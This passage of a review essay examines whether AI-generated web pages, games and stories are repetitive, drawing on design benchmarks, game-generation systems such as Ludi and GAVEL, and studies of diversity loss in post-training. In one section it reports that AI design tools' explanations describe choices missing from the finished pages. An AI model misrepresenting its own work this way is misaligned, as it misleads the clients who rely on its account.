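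Judging roughly from other figures in the paper, using two designers could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Two different models given the same brief produced pages 0.592 apart on average, hardly more than one model given two versions of a task. One model's pages for two unrelated tasks were 0.811 apart. If two different models each took one of a task's two briefs, their pages would probably be between 0.592 and 0.811 apart, still less than 0.902.

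The human designers were also recombining. They had access to public collections such as Behance, a site where designers display their work, and they adapted existing designs to the briefs. Their pages still varied much more than the models' pages, so recombination can produce varied work when designers draw on many sources. This weakens the argument that models' pages are alike because models only recombine.

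The researchers disclose that they all work for Kombai, which sells AI tools for interface design. None of the 15 models is Kombai's, but the company could benefit from evidence that general-purpose models produce repetitive designs. Kombai also collected the human designs, and its own gallery was one of the sources the designers could use. The differences are probably too large to be an artifact of the scoring, but they depend on this set of human designs, so an independent group should repeat the comparison with designs it collects itself.

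### Five tools on the same tasks

A second study, *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, July 2026), tested ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt on 24 tasks and compared the resulting 120 pages on overall appearance, colour and layout. It included no human designs.

Imteyaz and colleagues conclude that the tools converge in appearance and layout but vary more in colour. Their evidence for convergence is that the average distance between two tools' pages was similar for every pair, from 0.119 to 0.151 for appearance and from 0.181 to 0.211 for layout. But this shows only that the tools are about equally far apart. If every pair were 0.9 apart, the figures would be even more uniform and the pages very different. We would need to know how far apart pages made by people are on the same scale to judge whether 0.137, the average for appearance, is small, and the researchers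 acknowledge that they have no human reference. They also told every tool to work without outside libraries, which may have reduced the variety.

They mainly studied the explanations that these tools generate for their designs. About a quarter of the design choices in these explanations didn't fully appear in the finished page. A client may therefore read that a page was tailored to its audience when the page relies on familiar defaults.

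### Websites before generative AI

People had made websites more alike well before language models could build one. In *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design* (2021), Goree, Crandall and colleagues analysed 227,802 archived images of 10,482 websites, dating from 2003 onward. They compared two pages' layouts by dividing each page into nested rectangles and calculating the work needed to turn one arrangement into the other. They compared colour in the same way, using each page's mix of colours.

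Among 100 corporate websites with especially complete records, the average distance between the sites' layouts fell by 44% between 2010 and 2019, and the average distance between their colours fell by 32% between 2008 and 2019. Layouts also converged in two other samples, one of heavily visited sites and one of sites nominated for awards, but the colours in those samples, if anything, grew more varied.

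The sites' code became less similar over the period, so they weren't simply copying it from each other. But they increasingly used the same libraries, which supply ready-made code for common tasks such as menus and page layouts. Two sites that both used Bootstrap, a library from Twitter, tended to have especially similar layouts. This is better evidence than the correlation of 0.84 between visual similarity and support for mobile phones, because any two things that rose steadily after 2007 would be correlated.

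Interviews with 11 experienced web designers help explain the change. Several said they had turned to flexible layouts, often using a library, because pages now had to work on phones. Two mentioned Google's 2015 decision to favour pages that displayed well on phones. Another recalled software engineers moving into web design between 2012 and 2014 and relying too much on the libraries' default settings. Someone who accepts the first page a model produces is relying on defaults in much the same way.

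The models learned from a web whose sites had already grown more alike, so some of the sameness in their designs must come from there. The available studies don't show how much. Imteyaz and colleagues measured colour in nearly the same way as Goree and colleagues, so their results can be roughly compared. The average colour difference between two websites was 38.4 in 2005 and 32.9 in 2016. In 2026, the difference between pages made for the same task ranged from 20.6 for Claude and v0, the most similar pair of tools, to 39.7 for Bolt and ChatGPT, the least similar. If the scales match, some tools given identical instructions produced colours as different as those of unrelated websites in 2016.

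For layout, the studies used scales that can't be compared. The human designs in Design Creativity Bench are a poor substitute for the ordinary web, because designers usually put their more distinctive work on a site like Behance. A better test would collect real lenders' mortgage application pages, along with real pages for the other tasks, and score them the same way as the models' pages. If the real pages were about 0.6 apart, the models would only be reproducing the sameness of the web, but if the real pages were much further apart, the models would be adding to it.

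### When a familiar page is better

Rusia and colleagues argue that even a narrow brief leaves many good layouts to choose from. If so, sameness isn't necessarily a sign of competence, as it would be if each task had one best layout. For a page where an administrator assigns roles to clinic staff, they list 51 workable structures and have a language model estimate how conventional each design decision is. From these estimates, they calculate that two designers would choose the same structure only 3% of the time. But the estimates are a model's guesses, and real designers may well agree more often.

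The human designs are stronger evidence because they varied widely while meeting 98.0% of the requirements. Those requirements cover whether a page has the right content and controls, but not whether people find it easy to use, so some of the extra variety could make the pages harder to use without lowering that score.

Goree notes in The Conversation that visitors spend less time learning a site that works like others they know. Popular libraries also tend to meet accessibility standards better than one developer's own code, which helps people with impaired vision. But Goree also says that the web may lose much of its power as a form of creative expression, and that the companies behind the libraries may gain too much influence over how it looks.

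How distinctive an interface should be depends on the page. Most people want to find the password field on a settings page without thinking about it, while a restaurant wants its site to be recognisable. In dmwyatt's test, the AI judges gave Claude's settings page 3.0 out of 10 for originality and its personal blog 6.5, which roughly matches how distinctive each needs to be. In Design Creativity Bench, structural sameness differed less between kinds of page. The models' average creative range was 0.554 for settings pages and only 0.590 for listing pages, the most varied kind.

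Someone who sees only one page may not mind that thousands of others resemble it. *Generative UI*, a Google paper by Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026), compares generated pages with pages that hired web developers made for the same requests. Raters preferred the developer's page 50.0% of the time and the generated page 35.3%, with no preference in the rest. The generated pages did well, but the study measured the appeal of individual pages, not their variety.

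A generated page can also look familiar without having the practical benefits. One of the restaurant sites in the CodePen post had menu links that stopped working once a visitor opened the photo gallery. The other had grey text too pale to read comfortably and a form label that wasn't properly connected to its field, which can cause problems for people using screen readers. Imteyaz and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they checked whether pages followed basic principles of interaction, such as helping users avoid and recover from mistakes. On the tasks designed to test this, four of the five tools followed at most 6% of the principles.

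## Whether generated games go beyond known ones

A game can be new in how it looks, how it plays, or both, so people who argue about whether a generated game is new need to say which they mean. Most of the public evidence is one-shot demos, which prove little for either side.

Snake, Tetris and space shooters exist in thousands of public versions, many with their code. A model that writes a working Snake may be recalling one of those programs or working the game out from its rules, and a player can't tell which from the game itself. *ScriptDoctor* (Earle, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) mentions the suspicion that such games are at best minor variations on something the model has already seen. But a person chose the subject, as with the sheepdog game, so a familiar result doesn't show that the model can make only familiar games.

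More ambitious demos have the same problem. Many of the playable demos people posted on X in August 2026 resembled shooters such as *Call of Duty*, according to Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026). *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions *Saltline*, a first-person shooter whose first version Claude Fable 5.2 wrote from one prompt in about eight hours, without human feedback. That is impressive programming, but the first-person shooter is one of the best-known game genres.

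### Looks, themes, combinations and rules

A generated game can differ from earlier ones in its graphics, its theme, its combination of rules or the rules themselves. Applied to Tetris, the changes might be:

- New graphics: the blocks are made of glass.
- New theme: the blocks are cargo, and the player is loading a ship.
- New combination of rules: each completed row strikes an enemy in a role-playing battle, much as matched gems do in *Puzzle Quest*.
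- New rule: dropping a piece turns the whole screen 90 degrees towards the side where it landed.

The game developer Freya Holmér posted a prototype of the rotating version in March 2026, as PC Gamer's *After this game dev shared her prototype online* reported.

Graphics and themes are the easiest to change. In October 2026, the programmer Simon Willison released the code of *Battle Drones*, a strategy game that Claude had written. Within a day, Gabriel Turpin had changed its setting to France around 1900, with airships, steam-powered machines and French-sounding music. Willison (2026) was delighted with the new version but noted that it changed the look much more than the gameplay.

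It is as hard to tell a new rule from a new combination in games as it was with Duchamp's *Fountain*, since someone could describe Holmér's prototype as Tetris plus a rotating board. The distinction is exact for games written in a game description language, which has a fixed vocabulary of parts such as "hop" and "line". A new combination rearranges those parts, while a new rule needs a part that the language lacks. In one such language, *Ludax*, adding a single part expands the whole range of games it can describe (Todd, Padula and colleagues, 2025). The difference between rearranging parts and adding one is close to Boden's distinction between exploring a style and transforming it.

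### A raccoon heist from one prompt

Willison (2026) also documented a one-shot demo unusually well in *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*. Willison gave the model two images from a four-year-old tweet. One showed a description by GPT-3, an early language model, of a game about a team of thieving raccoons. The other was an imaginary screenshot of the game by the image generator DALL-E. The prompt asked for a 3D browser game that worked on phones and was fun and "a little surprising", and it left all other design decisions to the model.

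In the finished game, a raccoon sneaks around a neighbourhood at night, collects loot while avoiding guards with flashlights, and carries it back to a dumpster. The model had added several things that nobody requested:

- Loot piles up on the raccoon's back and slows it down.
- A seagull swoops on loot that the player hasn't collected.
- A slice of pizza gives six seconds of extra speed.
- From the third night, a guard dog hunts the raccoon by scent.

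The dog is the most interesting addition, and Willison thinks so too. The guards have to see the raccoon, but the dog can smell it from up to 12 units away, even through a wall, and gives up only when the raccoon is 17 units away. This rule is new to the game, so a player who has learned to hide must now also learn to keep their distance. But other games about sneaking and stealing already have guard dogs and heavy loot.

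The model also left out the main idea of the description, which was about a team. The other two raccoons just stand beside the dumpster. Willison judged the game an "impressive starting point" but "not a good game", partly because it was far too easy. Two days later, in *Moonlight & Mayhem*, Willison (2026) reported giving the same prompt to GPT-5.6 Sol. In that version, the player rescues two crewmates in a museum, and the three raccoons stand on each other's shoulders to steal a golden sardine. Each raccoon also had a giant eyeball floating over its head, which the model had not detected. The same prompt can evidently lead to quite different games, at least with different models.

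In August, Willison thought that only people could design fun games, but he changed his mind in less than three months. *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026) describes four enjoyable games made by prompting alone, and credits Claude Opus 5.5 in particular with better game design. Telling it to make *Battle Drones* "a LOT more fun" had worked.

These games still belong to known genres, such as spot-the-difference puzzles and strategy games like *Command & Conquer*. The oddest feature of *Battle Drones* is that nearby devices can play together by exchanging sounds through their microphones. Willison had asked Claude to try that idea in an earlier game. He now considers it "shockingly easy" to build games that play well, and says the new challenge is finding novel concepts.

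### Yavalath, from before language models

Board games allow a better test of novelty, because researchers have written down the rules of over a thousand of them in a common form. They also have an early success to learn from. For a doctoral thesis in 2008, Cameron Browne wrote Ludi, a program that designs board games. The thesis has the title *Automatic generation and evaluation of recombination games*, so Browne made no secret of the method:

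1. Ludi starts with the rules of existing games, written as code.
2. It combines and alters them to produce new sets of rules.
3. It plays the new games against itself.
4. It scores the play for qualities such as balance and excitement, and breeds further games from the better ones.

Players liked *Ndengrod* best and *Yavalath* second best of the games Ludi produced, as Nathan (2018) recounts in *Cameron Browne's "Automatic generation and evaluation of recombination games"*. The Spanish company nestorgames published both games.

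*Evolutionary Game Design* (Browne, 2011) describes the very short rules of *Yavalath*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagons, five to a side. A player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row without a fourth, so winning requires leaving a gap and filling it last. Suppose White has two pieces in a row, then an empty cell, then a third piece. Black must take the empty cell or lose next turn. But if that cell also completes a row of three for Black, Black loses by blocking. Good players plan several such forced moves ahead.

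Both rules were probably familiar. In noughts and crosses, a player wins by making a row, and many games have a reverse version in which the usual winning move loses. The forced moves come from combining the two rules and applying them to rows of adjacent lengths. So recombining old rules can produce a kind of play that neither rule produces alone.

According to Browne's web page *Yavalath*, the game ranked among the top 100 abstract games on the website BoardGameGeek in October 2011. A later article, also called *Evolutionary Game Design*, reports that Ludi's games inspired a new subgenre. That is close to what Boden means by transformational creativity, although the designers who copied the idea, rather than Ludi, turned one game into a genre.

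Ludi contained no language model, so the novelty of *Yavalath* didn't depend on knowing much about human culture. It came from Ludi producing many variations and playing them to find the few that worked. But Browne supplied the stock of rules and the criteria for good play, and human players then picked the best games. Browne also found that the first player can always win *Yavalath* unless an extra rule balances the game.

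### GAVEL's map of known games

In *GAVEL*, Todd, Piette and colleagues (2024) added a language model to this kind of search and checked the results against a catalogue. They used Ludii, the successor to Ludi, which at the time described 1,182 existing games. Their system works in five steps:

1. The researchers strip out the names of games and pieces, then train a code-writing model on 574 games by deleting one expression from the rules at a time and having the model restore it.
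2. The search starts from 14 other games that the model has never seen. It deletes a random expression from one of them, and the model writes something to fill the gap.
3. Random players try the new game 100 times. The system rejects it if one side wins far too often or if players seldom have a choice of moves.
4. Stronger computer players then play it ten times. The system scores it on six qualities, including how rarely it ends in a draw and how reliably a player who thinks ahead beats a random one.
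5. The system places the game on a map with 1,600 cells and keeps only the best game in each cell.

The score is a harmonic mean, so a single bad result lowers it sharply. Five results of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.77 but a harmonic mean of 0.39.

Ludii describes every game by 510 properties, such as whether the two sides are different. Todd and colleagues compressed these into two numbers, which give each game's position on the map, a grid of 40 by 40 cells. They counted a cell as novel if no existing game in Ludii occupied it. The table gives averages over three runs, along with two baselines.

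| Method | Cells with a playable game | Novel cells with a playable game | Novel cells with a score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 117.7 | 26.7 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 16.7 | 15.3 |
| Pure sampling | 89.0 | 14.7 | 11.3 |

GAVEL found about 22 games per run that scored well and lay in parts of the map without a known game. The 1,182 known games must leave at least 418 of the map's 1,600 cells empty, so the difficulty is finding a game that works in an empty cell, not finding the cell. The map is also crude, because its two numbers preserve only about 28% of the variation in the 510 properties. Two very different games may share a cell, and a small change may move a game into the next one.

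The training task raises much the same puzzle as image generators do. A model that had learned the task perfectly would restore every deleted rule and so never change a game. Todd and colleagues mostly avoid this by starting from games outside the training set, where the model can't simply recall the missing rule.

All of GAVEL's games are new combinations of existing terms, because the model writes in Ludii's vocabulary. A property that nobody had listed would not count toward a game's place on the map. The human games in Ludii can also be described as combinations of that vocabulary, because researchers wrote it to describe them. But the people who first thought of capturing a piece or connecting two edges of a board had no such vocabulary to work from.

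### Puzzles and video games

Video games are harder to catalogue. Earle and colleagues chose PuzzleScript, a small language for puzzle games on a grid, partly because they know roughly which games people have published in it. Their system, ScriptDoctor, shows a language model some human-made games and has it write a new one. A program then compiles the game, searches for solutions to each level, and returns the errors and results to the model. The model has ten attempts to produce a game in which every level has a solution of more than ten moves.

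Without examples or step-by-step reasoning, 30% of GPT-4o's games compiled and none had a solvable level. With both, 80% compiled and 55% had at least one solvable level. In 20% of trials, the best of the three models, o3-mini, made a game with every level solvable. These models are now old, so the low rates are weak evidence about current ones.

ScriptDoctor's results don't show whether the games were new, since Earle and colleagues didn't compare them with the published ones. In one puzzle by OpenAI's o1, the player pushes, pulls and slides crates on to targets, a combination they found "tricky but sensible". They also found that the most complex solutions often came from broken rules. In one of GPT-4o's games, a wizard can teleport through some walls but destroys others without moving, and the program solved the level by exploiting this. Such an accident may be new, but someone still has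 to recognise it as a good idea.

Mortar evolves the rules of video games directly. Nasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MORTAR*, store each game mechanic, such as summoning an ally, as a short piece of Python code. Because Python is a general programming language, the model isn't restricted to a fixed vocabulary of game parts. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini alters a mechanic, merges two, or looks at three and writes a different one.
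2. A computer player tries the new mechanic in a simple test world, and the system discards it if it fails.
3. The system builds whole games around the mechanic by adding others one at a time.
4. Five computer players of known strength play each game, and the mechanic earns credit if it helps the stronger ones to win.

The last step uses Kendall's τ to measure whether a game rewards skill, based on the idea that a good game does. Five players form ten pairs, and τ is the number of pairs that finish in the expected order minus the number that don't, divided by ten. In a game called *AllyCraft*, the only pair out of order was a player that moved at random and one that did nothing, so τ was (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

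Choosing mechanics by this search scored much higher in total than choosing them at random (31.2 against 9.9). But only about 17% of the games it built worked. The only evidence on novelty comes from a small study in which ten people compared six of the games in pairs. Eight of the ten found *HuntBreakout* more novel than *TreasureHunt*, a similar capture-the-flag game without breakable walls. But they were comparing one generated game with another, and breakable walls are an old idea in video games.

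*CreativeGame* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate new rules from new decoration. It defines a game's core as its rules, actions, goals and similar elements, and counts only changes to that core as structural. A language model first consults an archive of 774 mechanics and plans which ones to keep, add or remove. Other models then write the game, and a program checks that it runs. The system rewards the game for carrying out the plan, changing the core and using mechanics unlike those in the archive, and subtracts points if the changes are only cosmetic.

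Ma and colleagues describe four series of games that each start from a well-known one. In the original *Plants vs. Zombies*, the player places plants in rows to stop advancing zombies. In the first generated version, energy generators block the player's own shots. By the third, the blocked shots charge the generators, which release stronger attacks later, so blocking shots has become a useful tactic. This changes what the player has to think about and is better evidence of new rules than anything in the raccoon game.

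It is less clear whether anyone had used these rules before. A series that starts from *Fireboy and Watergirl* leads to a ghost that repeats the player's recorded moves, but *Braid* (2008) already had a shadow that does this. Comparing rules with the archive can't establish whether they are new, because the archive is small and the system adds its own successful mechanics to it. Ma and colleagues also complain that language models tend to rate everything 7 out of 10 for creativity. A language model gave their own games an average creativity score of about 7.0, and they haven't checked their scores against human judgment.

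### What has reached the shops

If generated games were often original, we might expect to see some hits by now. According to Caixin Global, Steam Next Fest, an event for trying out upcoming games, featured more than 8,400 demos in the first half of 2026, and over 1,000 of them carried a label saying they used AI. The Chinese platform TapTap saw more than 4,000 AI-made mini-games among its new titles, ten times as many as a year earlier. Caixin reports no comparable surge in creative breakthroughs and likens the flood to earlier waves of old games with new artwork. (The figures come from a digest of its article that Caixin itself marks as AI-generated.)

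This is weak evidence of a limit. The Steam figure doesn't show what the developers used AI for, and a game with some generated artwork may have rules designed entirely by people. An original game could also go unnoticed. Caixin says that tens of thousands of games appear on Steam each year and that Steam's recommendations often fail to show players the good ones.

The cloning of Holmér's prototype is more informative. Holmér had posted a 50-second clip of the rotating Tetris and asked, "Is this anything?" PC Gamer reported that the first imitation appeared in less than five hours. 404 Media's *AI Made Cloning Games Easier Than Ever* reported that Holmér eventually saw up to four, all made by "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and a model writes it. Charlie Greenman said that making one of them, *Rotris*, took several prompts and roughly a day.

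If the rotation rule was as new as it seemed, the models had no finished copy of the game to recall. They could build it anyway once somebody described the rule. This is evidence against the idea that models can only reproduce games from their training data, but Holmér came up with the rule. The clones may also make such ideas rarer. Holmér told 404 Media that the experience discourages posting unfinished work, and Lucas Pope, who made *Papers, Please*, has said something similar.

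People were cloning games long before they had AI models to help. In 2014, the puzzle game *Threes!* inspired *1024*, which led the 19-year-old Gabriele Cirulli to write *2048*. Within days, the company Ketchapp had released its own version under the same name. People now use models to clone games too. Parker (2026) reports in *Devs Behind Needle In A Haystack Clone Complain* that the makers of one clone accused a vibe coder of copying it byte for byte.

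### Why there is no striking AI game

The game designer Frank Lantz expected in 2021 that generative AI would lead to radically new kinds of play. Five years later, in *Why No AI Games?*, he finds no significant new kinds. He is discussing games that run a model while people play, not games whose code a model wrote. Such games include *AI Dungeon*, where a model continues the player's story, and *Suck Up!*, where players are vampires who try to talk AI characters into letting them in.

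Lantz offers three explanations. Developers have to pay another company whenever the game calls the model, and those costs nearly bankrupted the makers of the party game *Death by AI*. Most players also reject generative AI in games. But Lantz thinks a compelling enough game would have overcome both obstacles. The main reason, in Lantz's view, is that games are fun because a few simple, fixed rules interact in surprising ways. A language model is complicated and surprising from the start, and its loose logic is too much like other people's.

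One reader offered the browser game *Infinite Craft* as a counterexample, but Lantz had tried it and wasn't persuaded. Another replied that Lantz was looking for the wrong thing, because people already play with chatbots by asking them silly questions or running role-playing games in the chat. This is a fair point about play, but these uses aren't the striking new game Lantz was hoping for.

Lantz's argument about fun doesn't apply to games that a model writes but doesn't run. Once its code is finished, *Battle Drones* runs on fixed rules. If anything, the argument favours systems such as Ludi and GAVEL, which search for small sets of rules that interact well. *Yavalath*, which a computer designed, is a good example of the kind of fun Lantz describes.

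Some people reply that it is too early to judge games written by models. The AI investor Matt Shumer told Axios that anything "kind of possible today" will work properly within a year. Willison's change of mind between August and October supports this view when it comes to fun. We have no similar record of progress in novelty, because hardly anyone measures it.

The users may be part of the explanation. Many people who post demos ask for games they already know, and few are professional designers. Players' hostility probably also keeps some of the best designers away from these tools. In *A Game in a Day*, by Awiszus, Dockhorn and colleagues, the human designer mainly tested the game and gave feedback, while the AI decided what to change. That arrangement wastes a designer who has an idea like Holmér's. The users can't be all of the explanation, though, since Willison left the choices to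 the models and still got games of familiar kinds.

Models may also have a limit, but it would have to be narrower than critics usually claim. GAVEL's results strongly suggest that models can find new combinations of rules, at least when a program tests those combinations. No experiment has yet shown a model inventing a rule that is new to games as a whole, and none has compared enough generated rules with existing ones to show that models can't invent one.

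The shortage of original hits should also be judged against games made by people. Most of these are derivative, including very successful ones. As 404 Media points out, there would be no *Fortnite* without *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, and no *PUBG* without the Japanese film *Battle Royale*. More than 7,000 of the Next Fest demos had no AI label, and nobody seems to have counted how many of those were original.

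## What causes the sameness and what reduces it

Critics tend to treat the sameness of machine-made work as a limit of the models, while defenders tend to treat it as a default setting. Experiments can partly settle this. If a new prompt makes a trained model's stories or web pages more varied, the model could already produce that variety. If only retraining helps, the sameness is a limit of that particular model, not of learning from existing works in general. The case for a general limit would be strongest if nothing helped.

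### Stories before and after tuning

Post-training usually has three stages. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of answers ranked by people or other models, and finally earns rewards for answers that a program can check. OLMo's developers publish a copy of each model after every stage, so researchers can see at which stage variety disappears.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 versions of a small OLMo model, using 16 answers from each version to each prompt. One of its measures, the Vendi score, is the effective number of different works in a set. It equals 1 if all the works are the same, and the size of the set if they have nothing in common. Two works with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. On story prompts, the base model scored 6.9 and the fully tuned models scored about 2.6.

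An AI judge preferred the tuned stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Versions that skipped the first two stages and went straight to rewards kept nearly all of the base model's variety on stories, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time.

The choice of example answers seems to matter a good deal. One line of models imitated 2.3 million answers from just two other models and lost 62% of its variety at that stage, averaged over 15 kinds of task. A second line started from the first line's narrowed model and imitated answers from more sources. It finished the stage with 38% less variety than the base model, so more training of the same type restored some of the lost variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that imitating examples can make a model more or less varied, depending on the model and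 the examples.

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added human writing to the comparison. The researchers cut off 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* at four different points, had a larger OLMo model continue them, and compared the continuations with the original text. They used a classifier to label the emotion in each sentence. They also measured how unevenly each story moved between topics. A story that lingers on one subject and then jumps to another is more uneven than one that moves in regular steps.

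| *New Yorker* continuations | People | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style between stories (people = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

On most of these measures, the human stories lie between the base model and the tuned one, so the base model's variety is a poor target. Much of that variety is melodrama and erratic style. Li, Zhu and colleagues write that tuning moved the model's emotions farther from the human pattern. But in their figures, the tuned model is closer to people than the base model is on conflict and surprise, and about equally far from them on neutral sentences.

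Their design also avoids the problem of comparing one author with many. When the tuned model continued the same opening five times, its continuations varied in style only about 40% as much as the base model's. The tuned model also wrote in almost the same style whether it was continuing a *New Yorker* story or an amateur one, although the human stories differed sharply. But no readers judged whether the tuned stories felt flat. The base model received only the opening, while the tuned models were also instructed to continue it, so part of the drop to 40% may come from the instruction.

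Tuning narrows the content of answers in particular directions. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked base and tuned models from eight families for solutions to climate change, using 64 wordings of the question and collecting 50 answers to each. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for the large tuned models as for the small base models. If a base model mentioned it 20% of the time, for example, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to about 92%. Nuclear power, political change and alternative economic systems became less common. Answers about poverty also narrowed, with the average distance between the models' keywords falling from 0.71 to 0.59.

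Policy advice isn't creative work, and some narrowing there may be an improvement. The study also uses base models as a stand-in for the training data, so it doesn't measure how much variety models lose when they first learn from that data.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the narrowing to the people who rank answers during post-training. Psychologists have long known that people like what is familiar. If raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better, a model that learns their preferences perfectly will learn that bias too.

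Two formulas express the argument. Suppose a rater's score r for an answer y is its real quality q plus a bonus for being typical, where p(y) is the probability that the base model gives the answer:

r(y) = q(y) + α · log p(y)

Preference training raises the probability of high-scoring answers, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to where it started. The best compromise is

p_tuned(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

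If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. When α equals β, the power is 2, and three equally good jokes with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% end up at about 78, 20 and 2%. A temperature of 0.5 has the same effect on single words, but here it applies to whole jokes. With a stronger bias or a weaker penalty, the model would produce the first joke almost every time.

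Zhang and colleagues found this bias in preference data. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, raters tend to favour answers to which base models assign a high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. This supports the first formula, though it doesn't show how much of the sameness the bias causes.

The timing counts against this argument, because the OLMo models lost much of their variety while imitating examples, before they learned from any rankings. The bias could still have entered indirectly, since many of those examples came from models such as GPT-4, which had already gone through preference training.

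### Preferences that the base model already has

The typicality bonus can only strengthen a preference that already exists. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) examines where that preference comes from. The researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the topics they planned to test. This training taught the model only the format "time is a …", but the model already tended to produce particular comparisons for time, nostalgia, doubt and language.

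They then tried to change the favourites by adding one new metaphor for each topic. When the addition matched the model's existing favourite, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92% of its answers. When it matched the sixth most common comparison, that one appeared in 1 to 12%. Comparisons to food had no effect. After reading that time is a sandwich "made in the morning and eaten at noon", the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

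Fortier and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. The model did start using the sandwich metaphor once they put five to seven copies of it in the training set. A developer who wanted different metaphors could evidently train a model to use them.

In the experiment on untuned models, the models completed "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" with varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, 87% of Llama's answers were rivers. Two other untuned models answered "a thief" 85% and 76% of the time. Only the prompt had changed, so each model must have been capable of both varied and repetitive answers. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that the usual ways of formatting a prompt may suppress variety.

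Fortier and colleagues suggest that the convergence may arise from the training objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to its training text. They didn't test this, and a preliminary check found that how often a comparison appears in the training text doesn't by itself predict whether it will dominate. In theory, the objective should preserve variety, because a model that met it perfectly would give each metaphor the probability it has in the kind of text the model is continuing. A cheerful offer of help may simply mark the text as the kind in which people, or earlier chatbots, write conventional things. If so, the cause would be the data that the model associates with assistants, which developers can change.

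### Choosing the punchline first

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the training objective for a different reason. A language model learns to predict one token at a time, but some creative work depends on a choice that appears only at the end. In the paper's example, the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", the writer has to think of "sneakers" before connecting shoes and spies.

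Their simplest toy task removes everything but this choice. The researchers invent a set of parents, each with several children. The model sees examples that consist of two children followed by the parent they share, such as a₁, a₂, A. It then has to produce new examples, which means choosing a parent first but writing it last. The score is

creativity = (different outputs that are valid and not in the training set) / (all outputs)

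Suppose a model produces ten triplets. Three are copies from the training set, one is invalid because it pairs children of different parents, and the other six are valid and new, but two of those are identical. The identical two count once, so the score is 5 out of 10, or 0.5. The formula penalizes copying, invalid output and repetition together, which few measures of real stories or pictures do.

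On this task and three others, a 2-billion-parameter model scored higher and copied less when it learned to predict several tokens at once. Diffusion models, which don't write from left to right, also did comparatively well. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the weakness as inefficiency, since models that learn to predict one token at a time do learn the tasks, but less well. The tasks are tiny and artificial, and a large model that drafts a plan before answering may avoid the difficulty.

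Nagarajan and colleagues also trained a model with a random string in front of every example, then gave it new random strings. The model produced varied, original answers even when it always picked the most likely token, and it sometimes did better than a model sampled at a higher temperature. The researchers suspect that it is easier for a model to choose one idea at random and then write it out than to keep many ideas open at every word.

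### Temperature, bans and lists of answers

That would help explain why raising the temperature does so little to vary stories. If a model gives "river" a probability of 87% and one alternative 13%, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 still leaves "river" at 72%, while every other word in the story becomes more erratic. Karouzos and colleagues cite work showing that changing the temperature can't recover variety lost in training. A study cited in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that collections of machine-written texts added new content more slowly than human ones, even after changes to the prompts or sampling settings.

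There is less evidence about negative prompts, which tell a model what to avoid, and few studies test them directly on stories. The change from purple to cream web pages suggests that banning a model's most common choice may only replace it with the next most common one.

Some researchers have concluded, after testing a single change, that nothing done to a finished model can solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues said so in *Artificial Hivemind*, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the paper's only evidence was one sampling method, which slightly reduced extreme repetition. Karouzos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that stopping their models from reasoning before they answered didn't restore variety on most tasks.

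Asking a model for several answers at once produces more variety than asking for one at a time. Zhang and colleagues tell the model to write, for example, five jokes about coffee and give the probability of each. They then pick one at random. In creative writing, they report that this gives 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety. The model can avoid repeating its earlier answers because they are part of its input, and less typical answers are appropriate when the request is for a range.

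Asking for probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for many answers, using simple questions that have many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked plainly and 87.2% when asked for probabilities too. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

Other remedies have helped to some extent. In the climate study, the models' output became more varied when they brainstormed first, but it also mentioned clean transport less often. A model that other researchers had trained specially on climate questions kept more of the original variety. According to *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), having a model think in a mix of languages raises the maximum variety of its answers. Developers can also change the training,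 and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods that reward good answers for being rare or surprising. Further training on one author's books also changes a model's style.

### Mine-Sample-Render

Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, leave the choosing to a separate program. Their method has three steps:

1. A model compares small groups of existing works and lists the ways in which they differ. For web pages, these attributes include left-aligned text and a light neutral background. The model then labels every work in the collection.
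2. A program draws a set of attributes at random, roughly as often as they occur together in the collection, and leaves out any that conflict.
3. A second model makes a new work that follows the user's request and has the drawn attributes.

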